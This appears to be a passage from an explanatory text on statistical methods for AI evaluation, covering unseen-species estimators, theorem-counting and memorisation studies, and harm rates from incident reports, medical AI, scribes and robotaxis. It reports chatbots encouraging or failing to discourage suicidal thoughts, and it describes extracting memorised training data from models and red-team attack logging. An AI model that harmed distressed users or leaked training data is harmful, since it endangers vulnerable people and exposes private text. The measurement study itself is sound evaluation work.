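Matching errors pushed an estimate the other way in a 2026 audit of restaurant recommendations. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity where to eat and drink in two areas of Bali, using 96 questions and collecting 2,208 replies. The denominator was a census of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars listed on Google. The four systems recommended 689 of them, so 85.6% never appeared as a recommendation. (Norly, which sells AI-visibility tools to hospitality businesses, funded and conducted the study.)

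To find out how complete the census was, Pitenin compared it with an independent list from Foursquare, another directory of places. The first overlap estimate was unusable. The Foursquare list contained duplicates and outdated entries, and strict name matching failed to recognise many venues that were on both lists. Pitenin made three corrections:

- removing the duplicates, about 2% of the entries;
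- keeping only entries that Foursquare had refreshed since 2024;
- checking a random sample of 120 unmatched entries by hand, which showed that 33% of them were in the census after all.

After these corrections, about 1,789 of the 3,516 Foursquare entries (51%) were in the census. The estimated total is therefore 4,776 × 3,516/1,789, or about 9,400 venues. If the 120 entries came from the cleaned list, strict matching had found only about 930 of the 3,516 in the census, and the estimate without the hand check would have been about 18,000.

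With 9,400 as the denominator, the share of venues never recommended rises from 85.6% to at least 92.6%. The two figures describe different target populations. The venues found only on Foursquare were mostly small food stalls with little or no presence on Google, hotel bars and similar venues. The census is the better source for how a typical listed restaurant fares.

The estimate of 9,400 could be wrong in either direction. Pitenin notes that closed venues and remaining matching errors make it too high. But well-known venues are more likely to be on both lists, which makes it too low. Pitenin calls the 85.6% a floor because the systems almost never named a venue that was missing from the census. However, 12.1% of the valid mentions remained unmatched, and if some of those referred to census venues with no other recommendation, the true share is below 85.6%.

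### Kinds that turned up once or twice

A single search can also yield repeat observations if the evaluator records how often each kind of item occurs. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 independent trials, each producing exactly one failure, and observes 100 kinds of failure. Of these, 40 occurred once, 20 twice and 40 more than twice.

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the probability that the next trial will produce a kind not yet seen, is 40/1,000, or 4%. Suppose we leave out each trial in turn and check whether the other 999 include its kind. They don't for the 40 trials whose kind occurred only once, so 40 of the 1,000 trials would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

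The estimate is slightly too high on average because the reasoning behind it uses 999 trials to predict one more. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) gives a limit for this bias, which is 0.2 percentage points for 1,000 trials. Chance has a larger effect, with a 95% margin of about 1.7 points either way. Lee and Böhme also used a program to search for better formulas that combine more of the counts. The resulting estimators had a mean squared error about 80% of Good–Turing's.

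If no kind had occurred exactly once, the estimate would be 0%. That wouldn't prove the tester had seen everything, just as a test with no failures doesn't prove a model never fails.

The missing mass is a probability, and it doesn't say how many kinds are missing. The 4% could consist of 40 kinds that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring, or of 40,000 kinds that each have a one-in-a-million chance. Anne Chao's estimator, from 1984, gives a minimum:

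unseen kinds ≥ (kinds seen once)² ÷ (2 × kinds seen twice).

Here that is 40²/(2 × 20) = 40, so there are at least 140 kinds in all. The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur. If a kind occurs *λ* times on average, its chance of occurring zero times is e^−*λ*, once *λ*e^−*λ*, and twice *λ*²e^−*λ*/2. When every kind has the same *λ*, the number unseen equals the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. When *λ* differs between kinds, the number unseen is larger than this, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

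The minimum applies to expected counts, so a particular estimate can exceed the true number by chance or because of recording errors. Suppose 10 of the 40 kinds seen once were actually common failures that someone had logged under the wrong name. Removing them leaves 90 kinds, 30 of them seen once, and the estimated minimum falls from 140 to 90 + 30²/40, or about 113.

No similar formula gives a maximum, because any number of extremely rare kinds could exist without affecting the sample. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) notes that methods for estimating a full total have to assume a known minimum probability for every kind. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) therefore distinguishes between how much one could discover and how much one will discover. For software, these are the number of bugs that exist and the number that will appear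 in a given period. Without an assumed minimum probability, data can support a finite answer only for the second.

### How far a sample can predict

The naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years in the 1940s trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times, and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. The answer, in a form that Good and Toulmin later improved, comes from alternately adding and subtracting the counts:

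118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75.

If the further search is *t* times as long as the original, the formula multiplies the number of species seen once by *t*, the number seen twice by *t*², the number seen three times by *t*³, and so on, with the signs still alternating. If the two searches are the same length, every multiplier is 1. At *t* = 10, the first three multipliers are 10, 100 and 1,000, so a small chance variation in the number of species seen three times can outweigh all the other terms.

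Smoothed versions of the formula shrink the later multipliers, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that smoothed estimators can be reliable up to a value of *t* proportional to the logarithm of the sample size, and that no estimator can do better for every possible distribution. A sample a thousand times as large therefore extends the range only a little.

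Forecasts beyond that range depend on an assumption about the rare kinds. Eriksson uses a power law, under which new kinds keep appearing at a steadily declining rate and the total has no limit. The forecast is then

new kinds = kinds seen × [(1 + *t*)^*α* − 1],

where *α* is the share of the observed kinds that occurred once. In the invented test, *α* is 40/100. For 100,000 further trials, *t* is 100 and the forecast is 533 new kinds. If Chao's minimum is the true total, the forecast is only 40. The 1,000 trials can't show which assumption is right.

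### KnowSum and the theorems that models did not name

KnowSum applies these methods to the knowledge of language models. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, wanted to know how many mathematical theorems a model could name if someone kept asking. The procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the model 30,000 times, with the same prompt, for 20 theorems.
2. Look up every answer in Wikipedia, MathSciNet and ProofWiki, and discard any that none of them contains.
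3. Treat answers that lead to the same page as one theorem.
4. Count how many theorems appeared once, how many appeared twice, and so on.
5. Use a smoothed formula to predict how many new theorems would appear in 100 times as many further answers.

The estimated total is the number of theorems observed plus the number predicted to be unseen. There are two counts, one using a narrow definition that includes only items with "theorem" in their names, and one using a broad definition that also includes lemmas, laws, formulas, conjectures and seven other types of item.

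| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Named, broad definition | Estimated total, broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 2,289 | 2,645 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,717 | 2,640 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 1,266 | 1,703 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 1,313 | 2,481 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 974 | 2,410 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 663 | 1,385 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 162 | 203 |
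| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 147 | 293 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 122 | 478 |

GPT-3.5 named 166 more theorems than GPT-4o, but its estimated total is 125 lower. The order reverses because GPT-4o named a larger share of its theorems only a few times. GPT-3.5 had more theorems at every frequency, but GPT-4o's counts fell more sharply as frequency rose. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4o has more theorems left to name, and they consider the estimated ranking more plausible because GPT-4o learned from more text.

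GPT-4o also overtakes GPT-3.5 under the broad definition of a theorem, so this reversal doesn't depend on the definition. Other reversals do depend on it. Qwen2.5 is ahead of GPT-3.5 when only theorems count (1,162 against 1,064) but well behind under the broad definition (1,385 against 1,703).

Some of the estimated totals can't be right. Every theorem also counts under the broad definition, so the broad total must be at least as large as the total for theorems, but it is smaller for DeepSeek-V3 (203 against 241) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (478 against 515). In a similar test with disease names, Mistral 7B's estimated total was 1,723 for diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 for all human diseases. Errors of this size make it hard to rely on a 125-theorem gap between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and the table gives no margins of error.

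The answers also aren't independent. The model names theorems in lists of 20, and it is unlikely to repeat a theorem within a list and may go on to related ones. Eriksson discusses the same problem with packs of trading cards, where each pack is an independent draw but the cards inside it are not. If each list is treated as a pack, the theorem test has 30,000 independent observations rather than 600,000. Eriksson shows that the unsmoothed formula still performs well on such data when the search ahead is no longer than the original one, but this result doesn't cover predictions 100 times as far ahead.

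Li and colleagues tested their predictions by hiding part of the data and using the remaining half, third or quarter of the answers to predict how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions closely matched the true counts, which is good evidence for values of *t* up to 3. But the published totals use a *t* of 100, which means predicting another 60 million answers from 600,000. The natural logarithm of 600,000 is about 13. This isn't an exact limit, because Orlitsky and colleagues' range is only proportional to the logarithm, but 100 is far beyond what the theory or the hidden-data test supports.

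The error guarantee is too weak to be useful at that distance. The proven limit on the smoothed estimator's error is roughly *n*^(−1/*t*), up to a constant factor, on a scale where always guessing half of the largest possible number scores 0.25. For 600,000 answers, this expression is about 0.01 at *t* = 3 and 0.88 at *t* = 100. The limit describes the worst case, and KnowSum may do better on real models, but nobody has tested that.

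The researchers chose 100 because their estimates levelled off at around 80. This might suggest that the models were running out of theorems, but the smoothed formula levels off whatever the data. It uses only the first *k* counts, with *k* set to 6, 8 or 10. With *k* = 6, as *t* grows, the predicted number of unseen theorems approaches

6*n*₁ − 15*n*₂ + 20*n*₃ − 15*n*₄ + 6*n*₅ − *n*₆,

where *n*₁ is the number of theorems seen once, *n*₂ the number seen twice, and so on. This expression doesn't contain *t*, so searching further can't change it. If a model never repeated itself at all, the data would place no limit on the total, yet at *t* = 100 the formula would put it at 6.8 times the number seen with *k* = 6 and at 10.5 times with *k* = 10. (For the real theorem counts, the researchers found that the choice of *k* made little difference.)

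KnowSum estimates how many theorems a model would name in reply to a certain prompt at a certain sampling setting, which is not the same as how many it "knows", the word used in the paper's subtitle. A model could recognise and explain many theorems that it would never list. The estimated totals rose when the prompt gave clearer instructions or requested 20 theorems instead of 10, and when the sampling setting made replies more varied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated total was 201, against 1,331 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3. That gap more plausibly reflects how much each model varies its lists than how much mathematics it has learned.

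The simplest way to test the reversal would be to keep asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o for theorems and see whether GPT-4o's count overtakes.

### Memorised training text

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) had already run a test of that kind on memorised text in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, and the total number they could reproduce is unknown. The researchers had nine open models generate a billion tokens each, then searched the training data for exact copies of any 50-token string in the output.

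Between 0.1% and 1.5% of the output was memorised, depending on the model. That percentage has a known denominator, but it doesn't measure how much a model has memorised, because a model could reach it by repeating one passage thousands of times. The researchers therefore counted the distinct memorised strings and estimated how many more they had not seen.

They rejected the Lincoln–Petersen estimator because a model is much more likely to produce some memorised strings than others. The same strings keep turning up, as the easy flaws do, so the estimate is too low. They instead used a method based on Good–Turing and called the results lower bounds.

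| Model | Distinct strings in a billion tokens | Estimated lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 811,384 | 4.4 million |
| GPT-Neo 6B | 591,475 | 3.6 million |

When they generated 500 times as much text with GPT-Neo 6B, they extracted more than 30 million distinct strings, over eight times the estimate. The ranking of the two models also reversed. Pythia started repeating itself sooner, and GPT-Neo turned out to have memorised more.

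The lower bound for GPT-Neo was correct, since the true number was higher. But ranking the models by their lower bounds would have been a mistake, because a model with at least 4.4 million strings may have fewer than one with at least 3.6 million. The estimates here kept the observed order of the models, which was wrong, whereas the estimates in KnowSum reversed the observed order of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

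A researcher who has the training data can avoid estimating a hidden total by giving the model the beginnings of known passages and checking whether it continues each one word for word. The denominator is then the number of passages tried. Nasr and colleagues report that earlier studies of this kind found many models had memorised roughly 1% of their training data. Later work, such as *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, a 2025 conference paper cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, measures the probability that a model will reproduce each known passage. This approach suits questions about a particular book or document, but it doesn't show what an outsider without the training data could extract.

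### Undiscovered software faults

Software testers face the same question when a long series of tests stops finding new bugs. Böhme's *STADS* (2018), short for "software testing and analysis as discovery of species", treats each test input like a trapped butterfly. The species are whatever the tester wants to count, such as crashes, bugs or parts of the program the input reached, and one input can belong to several species. The residual risk, another name for the missing mass, is the probability that the next input will reveal a new species.

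*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) extends this to forecast how the risk will fall if testing continues. In the invented test, the risk is 4% after 1,000 trials. If it comes from 40 unseen kinds of failure, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per trial, another 1,000 trials will reduce it to about 1.5%. If it comes from 40,000 kinds, each with a one-in-a-million chance, it will stay at almost exactly 4%. A tester who assumes the smaller number of kinds may stop testing too early.

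The 4% is also a chance per *test*, which may differ from the chance in ordinary use or under attack.

Many testing programs adapt to earlier results, which breaks the assumption of independent trials. *STADS* acknowledges that in search-based testing, what later inputs discover depends on how well earlier ones did. If the program has recently learned to reach a new part of the code, its next input may be much more likely to find something than the average over the whole run suggests.

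*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) finds a similar problem with AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, check them and retrain on the ones that pass. Good–Turing can estimate how much of such a system's current output is missing from a batch. Because the missing output may include invalid results and discoveries from earlier rounds, this doesn't show how likely the system is to produce a valid result that nobody has found before.

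They also show that checking errors matter more as a search goes on, just as a judge's false alarms matter more when harm is rare. For example, if false discoveries stay at 0.5% of a system's output while genuine new discoveries fall from 5% to 0.1%, the false share of apparent discoveries rises from one in eleven to five in six. If each false discovery is different, each also counts as a kind seen once, which makes the search look less complete than it is.

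Work that uses these estimators in red teaming of AI models is hard to find, if it exists. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) is an example of current practice. It reports six measures, including the number of distinct confirmed vulnerabilities found per unit of time and how many of six threat categories they cover, but none of these measures estimates how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered.

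A red team could produce such an estimate by logging every successful attack, including repeats, and grouping the attacks into kinds. Many teams log only distinct vulnerabilities, so they would have to start recording repeats. They would also have to decide how to group attacks before they started. If every rewording of an attack counts as a new kind, nearly all kinds will occur once and the estimated total will be very large, whereas with only six broad categories the search will soon appear complete. The team could treat each campaign as a trial, as in Kaur's analysis, and count how many campaigns found each kind of vulnerability. With only a handful of campaigns, the estimates would be very rough.

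## Harm rates when the amount of use is unknown

A team that tests a model can log its own trials. After release, most failures happen where no evaluator is watching, and the evidence arrives as news stories, complaints and lawsuits. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = harm rate × exposure × probability that someone reports a harm.

The harm rate is the number of harmful events per use, and exposure is the number of uses. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a year and causes harm in one of every 10,000, and one in ten of those harms reaches a public database. In the first year, there are 1,000 harms and 100 reports. The next year, there are 200 reports.

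| What happened | Harm rate | Exposure | Probability of a report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 10% | 100 |
| The system got worse | 2 in 10,000 | 10 million | 10% | 200 |
| Use doubled | 1 in 10,000 | 20 million | 10% | 200 |
| Reporting doubled | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 20% | 200 |
| The system got safer while use and reporting doubled | 0.5 in 10,000 | 20 million | 20% | 200 |

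An evaluator can't tell the last four rows apart from the reports alone, although the harm rate doubles in one and halves in another. Partial knowledge of the other factors does put bounds on the change in the harm rate. For example, if reports doubled, and the evaluator knows that use tripled and is confident that the probability of a report did not fall and at most doubled, then the harm rate fell by between one third and two thirds.

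The formula also assumes that every report describes a different, real harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news coverage. The database held 565 reports of 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, and 1,114 reports of 296 incidents involving deepfakes. Deepfakes had about four times as many incidents but only about twice as many reports. There was also no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

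### Three denominators for medical AI

Santoro considers the missing denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. He argues that new reporting laws will produce more counts of harm without the exposure data needed to interpret them. For deepfakes, nobody has agreed whether the denominator should be the files people generate, the people who see them, or the situations in which one could do damage.

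His main example is medicine, where hospitals already track injuries. His three denominators, listed earlier, can give very different rates. Suppose a hospital records eight injuries in one month among 1,000 patient encounters in which an AI system was active. During those encounters, the system produced 200,000 outputs, and clinicians responded to 4,000 of its recommendations.

| Denominator | What it includes | Can hospitals count it? | Injury rate |
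|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | Every prediction, score or warning, whether or not a clinician sees it | Current records can't trace an injury to a particular output | 0.004% |
| AI-assisted decision | Every recommendation to which a clinician responds | Most health records don't mark these decisions, but they could | 0.2% |
| Patient encounter | Every encounter in which an AI system is active | Existing data give a rough count | 0.8% |

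If a software update recalculated every risk score twice as often, the harm rate per output would halve even though just as many patients were harmed. The rate per encounter avoids this problem, but it counts encounters where the system played a trivial part the same as those where it drove the diagnosis. Decisions are the most promising of the three denominators, because they are the point at which AI can affect care and better record-keeping would make them countable.

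Santoro adds that each choice implies a different view of who is responsible, and that none of the three rates shows whether AI caused the injuries. If similar patients treated without AI suffer injuries in 0.9% of encounters, the hospital's 0.8% may be an improvement. He also wants the rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. The hospital's eight injuries could be four among 800 insured patients (0.5%) and four among 200 uninsured ones (2%), a difference the overall rate would not show.

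### Six phases, tested on California's collision reports

Public health agencies often have to act before they can calculate a reliable rate, so they classify an outbreak by its stage. Abraham and colleagues adapted this idea to AI incidents, with six phases:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents are sporadic.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use.
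4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate has settled at a high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe results.
6. Rare and mitigated: controls keep incidents infrequent and mild.

The researchers tested the approach on autonomous vehicles because California's records on them are better than almost any other source of data on AI. Companies that test these vehicles on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The researchers assigned each month one phase from the AI Incident Database and another from the California reports, using rules based on how high the count was and whether it was rising.

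The phases matched in 15.3% of the months. Some matches would occur by chance, just as two people tossing coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Given how often each source assigned each phase, chance agreement was 9.7%, so kappa was (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097), or 0.062. The public database revealed almost nothing about the phase that the mandatory reports indicated. (The comparison covers 85 months by the paper's count, though the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.)

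Part of the disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the first phase. California recorded at least one collision every month, so it was never in that phase. The phases could therefore have matched in at most 39 months, which limits kappa to about 0.4. They matched in 13 of those 39. Kappa for the 39 months alone is about 0.15, still poor, if California's phases were distributed over those months as they were over the whole period.

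Other comparisons were no better. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

The California phases are themselves an imperfect standard. The paper defines a phase by incidents relative to use, but the mileage data ran only from December 2020 to November 2024, so the researchers had to use incident counts for other months. While mileage was available, incidents per million miles appeared to fall and the number of incidents stayed flat. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growing deployment, rather than growing risk, accounts for the incidents. But the *p*-value was 0.274, so a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant.

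The paper concludes that experts should assign the phases, using the statistics as one input. As a demonstration, the researchers read the database's reports and picked three turning points, including the arrival of the company Cruise in June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. They consider two of the three a match for shifts in the California data, but the match is loose because the nearest shifts the algorithm found were in December 2021 and August 2023. The paper also doesn't describe an independent panel that made the judgments without knowing the history.

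For deepfakes, where no mandatory reports exist, the researchers used a proxy denominator: the number of stars given to eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A star is a kind of bookmark, and someone who leaves one may make thousands of deepfakes or none. After adjusting for stars and media attention, the researchers found that incidents had risen to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there. Under their rules, the new level counted as endemic and mitigated, but they changed the label to unmitigated because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level.

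### When the developer knows the exposure

OpenAI knows how many people use ChatGPT and how many messages they send. Its October 2025 figures for signs of distress, given earlier, ranged from 0.01% of messages to 0.15% of weekly users, depending on the sign and whether OpenAI counted messages or users. Even with complete usage records, these percentages leave several questions open.

The share of users affected depends on the period measured. The 0.15% of ChatGPT users with explicit signs of suicidal planning is a weekly share. Among people who use ChatGPT all year, the yearly share is somewhere between 0.15%, if the same people show these signs every week, and 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if different people do each week.

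OpenAI notes that some users fall into more than one of the three categories (psychosis or mania, suicidal planning and emotional reliance), so the share of users in at least one is between 0.15%, the largest single share, and 0.37%, the sum of all three.

Detection adds more uncertainty. OpenAI explains that it has to accept some false alarms in order to find a useful share of the real cases. The true share of users is

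share flagged × precision ÷ recall.

If the system flags 0.15% of users, the true share depends on its precision (the share of flags that are correct) and its recall (the share of real cases it finds). If both are 50%, the errors cancel and the true share is 0.15%. With 80% precision and 40% recall, the true share would be 0.3%. With 50% precision and 90% recall, it would be about 0.08%. OpenAI published neither its precision nor its recall, and it warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improve.

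Two OpenAI updates in 2026 gave no new rates. In February, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported safer replies on test conversations only. By September, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the 0.15% rate still held, growth alone would have raised the number of people showing signs of suicidal planning each week from about 1.2 million in October 2025 to 1.5 million.

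### From distress to harmful replies

A user in distress may not have received a harmful reply. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated the number of conversations in which a person in the United States sought support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

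| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with an undesired reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Total harm rose while harm per conversation fell, which the framework calls "mitigating". The other categories are "escalating", "concentrating" (less exposure but more harm per use), "receding" and "unclassifiable".

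The direction of the trend is more credible than the totals. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of conversations by applying OpenAI's 0.15% rate to every month of both years and to all the main chatbots. The threefold rise therefore reflects estimated growth in use and doesn't show whether distress became more or less common among users. The shares of undesired replies came from OpenAI's tests on conversations it chose because they were likely to go wrong, and OpenAI states that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The true number of undesired replies may therefore be far below 4 million.

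Mengesha and colleagues also ran a simulation to allow for error in the four totals. It gave a 59% probability to "mitigating", 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating". The simulation varied the harm and exposure totals independently, even though the harm totals were calculated from the exposure totals. An error in the number of conversations would affect both and cancel out of the harm per conversation, so whether that rate fell depends only on the test results.

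Incident counts could instead suggest that chatbots had become more dangerous, since the AI Incident Database contained two matching individual cases in 2024 and six in 2025. Counting harms rather than cases makes the comparison between years meaningless. The total number of harms in 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025, mainly because of two entries that weren't individual cases. One covered OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

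The framework works less well for deliberate attacks, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues found both cyberattacks and deepfake scams unclassifiable.

### Error rates for AI medical scribes

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. Evaluators can inspect every note, so exposure is known, but published error rates still use different denominators. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes in mid-2026, producing 565 notes. One language model proposed 13,678 possible errors and discarded the less important ones. A panel of models then tried to refute the remaining 5,898 and rejected all but 618.

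| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with at least one confirmed error | 177/565 | 31.3% |
| Confirmed findings per note | 618/565 | 1.09 |
| Distinct errors per note, after merging repeats | about 265/565 | 0.47 |
| Consultations with at least one faulty note | between 60 and 129, of 142 | 42–91% |

The last row follows from the published counts. One scribe wrote a single note for each consultation, and 60 of its notes had errors, so at least 60 consultations were affected. At most 129 were affected, because the 40 consultations that the researchers wrote themselves led to only 27 faulty notes, so at least 13 of those consultations had no faulty notes.

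Other studies use sentences as the denominator. Fox and colleagues cite an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in notes, and omissions in 3.45% of the sentences in transcripts. These percentages can't be added, because an omitted fact has no sentence in the note and must be counted against the transcript. Converting them into a rate per note requires more information. If errors were independent, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would mean that 26% of 20-sentence notes and 45% of 40-sentence notes contained invented content. If errors tended to occur together, both figures would be lower.

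Some audits report what share of all errors were omissions. That share was 23% in Fox and colleagues' audit, but between 54% and 86% in the audits they compared with theirs. The share depends on how many other errors an audit finds, so 20 omissions would be 67% of all errors if there were 10 others, but 25% if there were 60. The disagreement nearly disappears when studies report the share of notes with omissions instead. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, and a study in which physicians checked their own AI-drafted notes found them in 18%.

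Even rates per note are comparable only if the reviewers applied similar standards. When Fox and colleagues re-reviewed about a fifth of the notes, changing only the instructions, the share of proposed errors that the reviewing model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of those notes were judged to contain an error, depending on the standard.

Clinicians who checked samples of the results upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be real errors, though the panel had rated these important. The strict standard probably misses many errors, but the check can't rule out that clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone has flagged.

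### Crashes per mile

Autonomous vehicles are the best-measured case. Companies such as Waymo, which runs robotaxi services, publish their crash rates beside rates for human drivers, but the comparison depends on which crashes and which miles the human figure covers. Suppose a robotaxi fleet that drives only on city streets has 3 injury crashes and 12 contacts of any kind per million miles. Suppose also that police records show 4 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers on city streets and 1 on motorways, and that people drive half their miles on each. The fleet's injury crash rate is then lower than the human rate on city streets but higher than the human average of 2.5 across both kinds of road. Comparing the fleet's 12 contacts with human injury crashes would make the fleet look worse still.

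| Comparison | Robotaxi | Human | Robotaxi ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any robotaxi contact against police-recorded injury crashes, all roads | 12 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Injury crashes, all roads | 3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Injury crashes, city streets | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| The same, if police records miss a third of human injury crashes | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |

The first row isn't informative because it compares different kinds of event. The second makes the robotaxis look worse because they drive only where crashes are common. The third is a fair comparison if police records are complete. The fourth corrects for unreported crashes, but the correction has to come from surveys or other estimates. If police miss a fifth of injury crashes instead of a third, the human rate is 5 and the ratio is 0.6. Since the correction always makes the robotaxis look better, a company that applies it should also publish the ratio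 without it.

Confusing the number of crashes with the number of vehicles in crashes can introduce a further error. Suppose two cars each drive a million miles and collide once, with each other. There were 0.5 crashes per million miles, but each car was in one crash per million miles. A company that counts every crash involving its own vehicles should compare its rate with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes per mile. If it uses the number of human crashes per mile instead, its cars will look up to twice as dangerous, compared with human drivers, as they are, assuming no crash involves more than two vehicles.

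The numerator and denominator must also cover the same kind of driving. Abraham and colleagues left Tesla's cars out of their expert reading of the incidents because a human was supervising the cars. A rate that omits those crashes must also omit the miles those cars drove.

Deaths are much harder to compare than injuries. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

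### Disproportionality: comparing the mix of reports

Drug regulators have long had reports of side effects without knowing how many people took each drug. They check whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. The same calculation would work for chatbots, as in this invented example:

| | Self-harm reports | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 30 | 70 | 100 |
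| All other chatbots | 60 | 540 | 600 |

Self-harm accounts for 30% of the reports about X and 10% of those about the others. The proportional reporting ratio is 30% ÷ 10%, or 3. The reporting odds ratio multiplies the table's diagonals:

(30 × 540) ÷ (70 × 60) = 3.9,

with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3 to 6.4.

The method does not need exposure data because exposure cancels out of the odds ratio. Each number in the table is a harm rate times exposure times the probability of a report. X's exposure affects both of its numbers equally, and the same is true for the other chatbots. The reporting probabilities cancel only if the ratio of the probability of reporting self-harm to that of reporting other harms is the same for X as for the other chatbots. If a lawsuit draws attention to self-harm involving X, the odds ratio will rise even if X has not changed.

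A high ratio also doesn't show that X causes more self-harm per use. Suppose people use X half as much as all the other chatbots combined and are equally likely to report harm from any chatbot. X has 30 self-harm reports for one unit of use and the others have 60 for two, so their self-harm rates are identical. X has the higher ratio only because it causes fewer harms of other kinds, with 70 reports of them per unit of use compared with 270 for the others. If people instead use X a tenth as much as the others, the same reports mean that its self-harm rate is five times theirs.

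Disproportionality is therefore a way to decide what to investigate, but it can't rank systems by safety or estimate how many people a system harms. It requires enough reports about each system. The AI Incident Database contained only about 1,200 incidents of all kinds in October 2025, so most such tables would have very small numbers. The method isn't among those that Abraham and colleagues list, and if anyone has applied it to a general database of AI incidents, the work is not well known.

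### Induced exposure: using bystanders to measure traffic

Traffic researchers have a different method for crashes without mileage data. In a collision between two vehicles where only one driver is at fault, the other driver was, roughly speaking, just there. The drivers who were not at fault can therefore serve as a sample of the traffic. Suppose police investigate 1,000 such collisions:

| | At fault | Not at fault |
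|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 10 | 40 |
| Human drivers | 990 | 960 |

Robotaxis make up 4% of the drivers who were not at fault, which suggests that they account for 4% of the traffic. They make up only 1% of those at fault. Relative to human drivers, their rate of causing collisions is

(10 ÷ 40) ÷ (990 ÷ 960) = 0.24,

or about a quarter.

The estimate is wrong if robotaxis are more or less likely than other cars to be hit. If they brake abruptly, so that drivers behind run into them twice as often as into other cars, the 40 collisions represent the same amount of driving as 20 would for other cars, and the ratio is about 0.48. If they avoid half of the collisions that other drivers would have caused, the 40 represent as much driving as 80 would for other cars, and the ratio is about 0.12. Errors in assigning fault also affect the estimate, especially if the company's own account of the crash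 is the main evidence.

Induced exposure gives a relative rate, so it can't give crashes per mile. It also doesn't cover single-vehicle crashes unless the researcher assumes that the same sample of traffic applies to them.

Researchers have used versions of this method to evaluate driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking. Applications to other AI incidents are hard to find, and the method would be difficult to transfer, since it requires events that involve a system merely because it is in use. Billing complaints might roughly indicate how many people use each chatbot, but only if the companies were equally likely to make billing mistakes and their customers equally likely to complain.

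## Scores measured against human performance or human work

Evaluators also compare AI systems with people on tasks that have no known best result. For example, nobody knows the fastest possible version of most computer programs, and some video games let a skilled player collect points almost without end. To report a percentage on such a task, the evaluator has to choose a result to count as 100%, usually a human's score or the best score on record.

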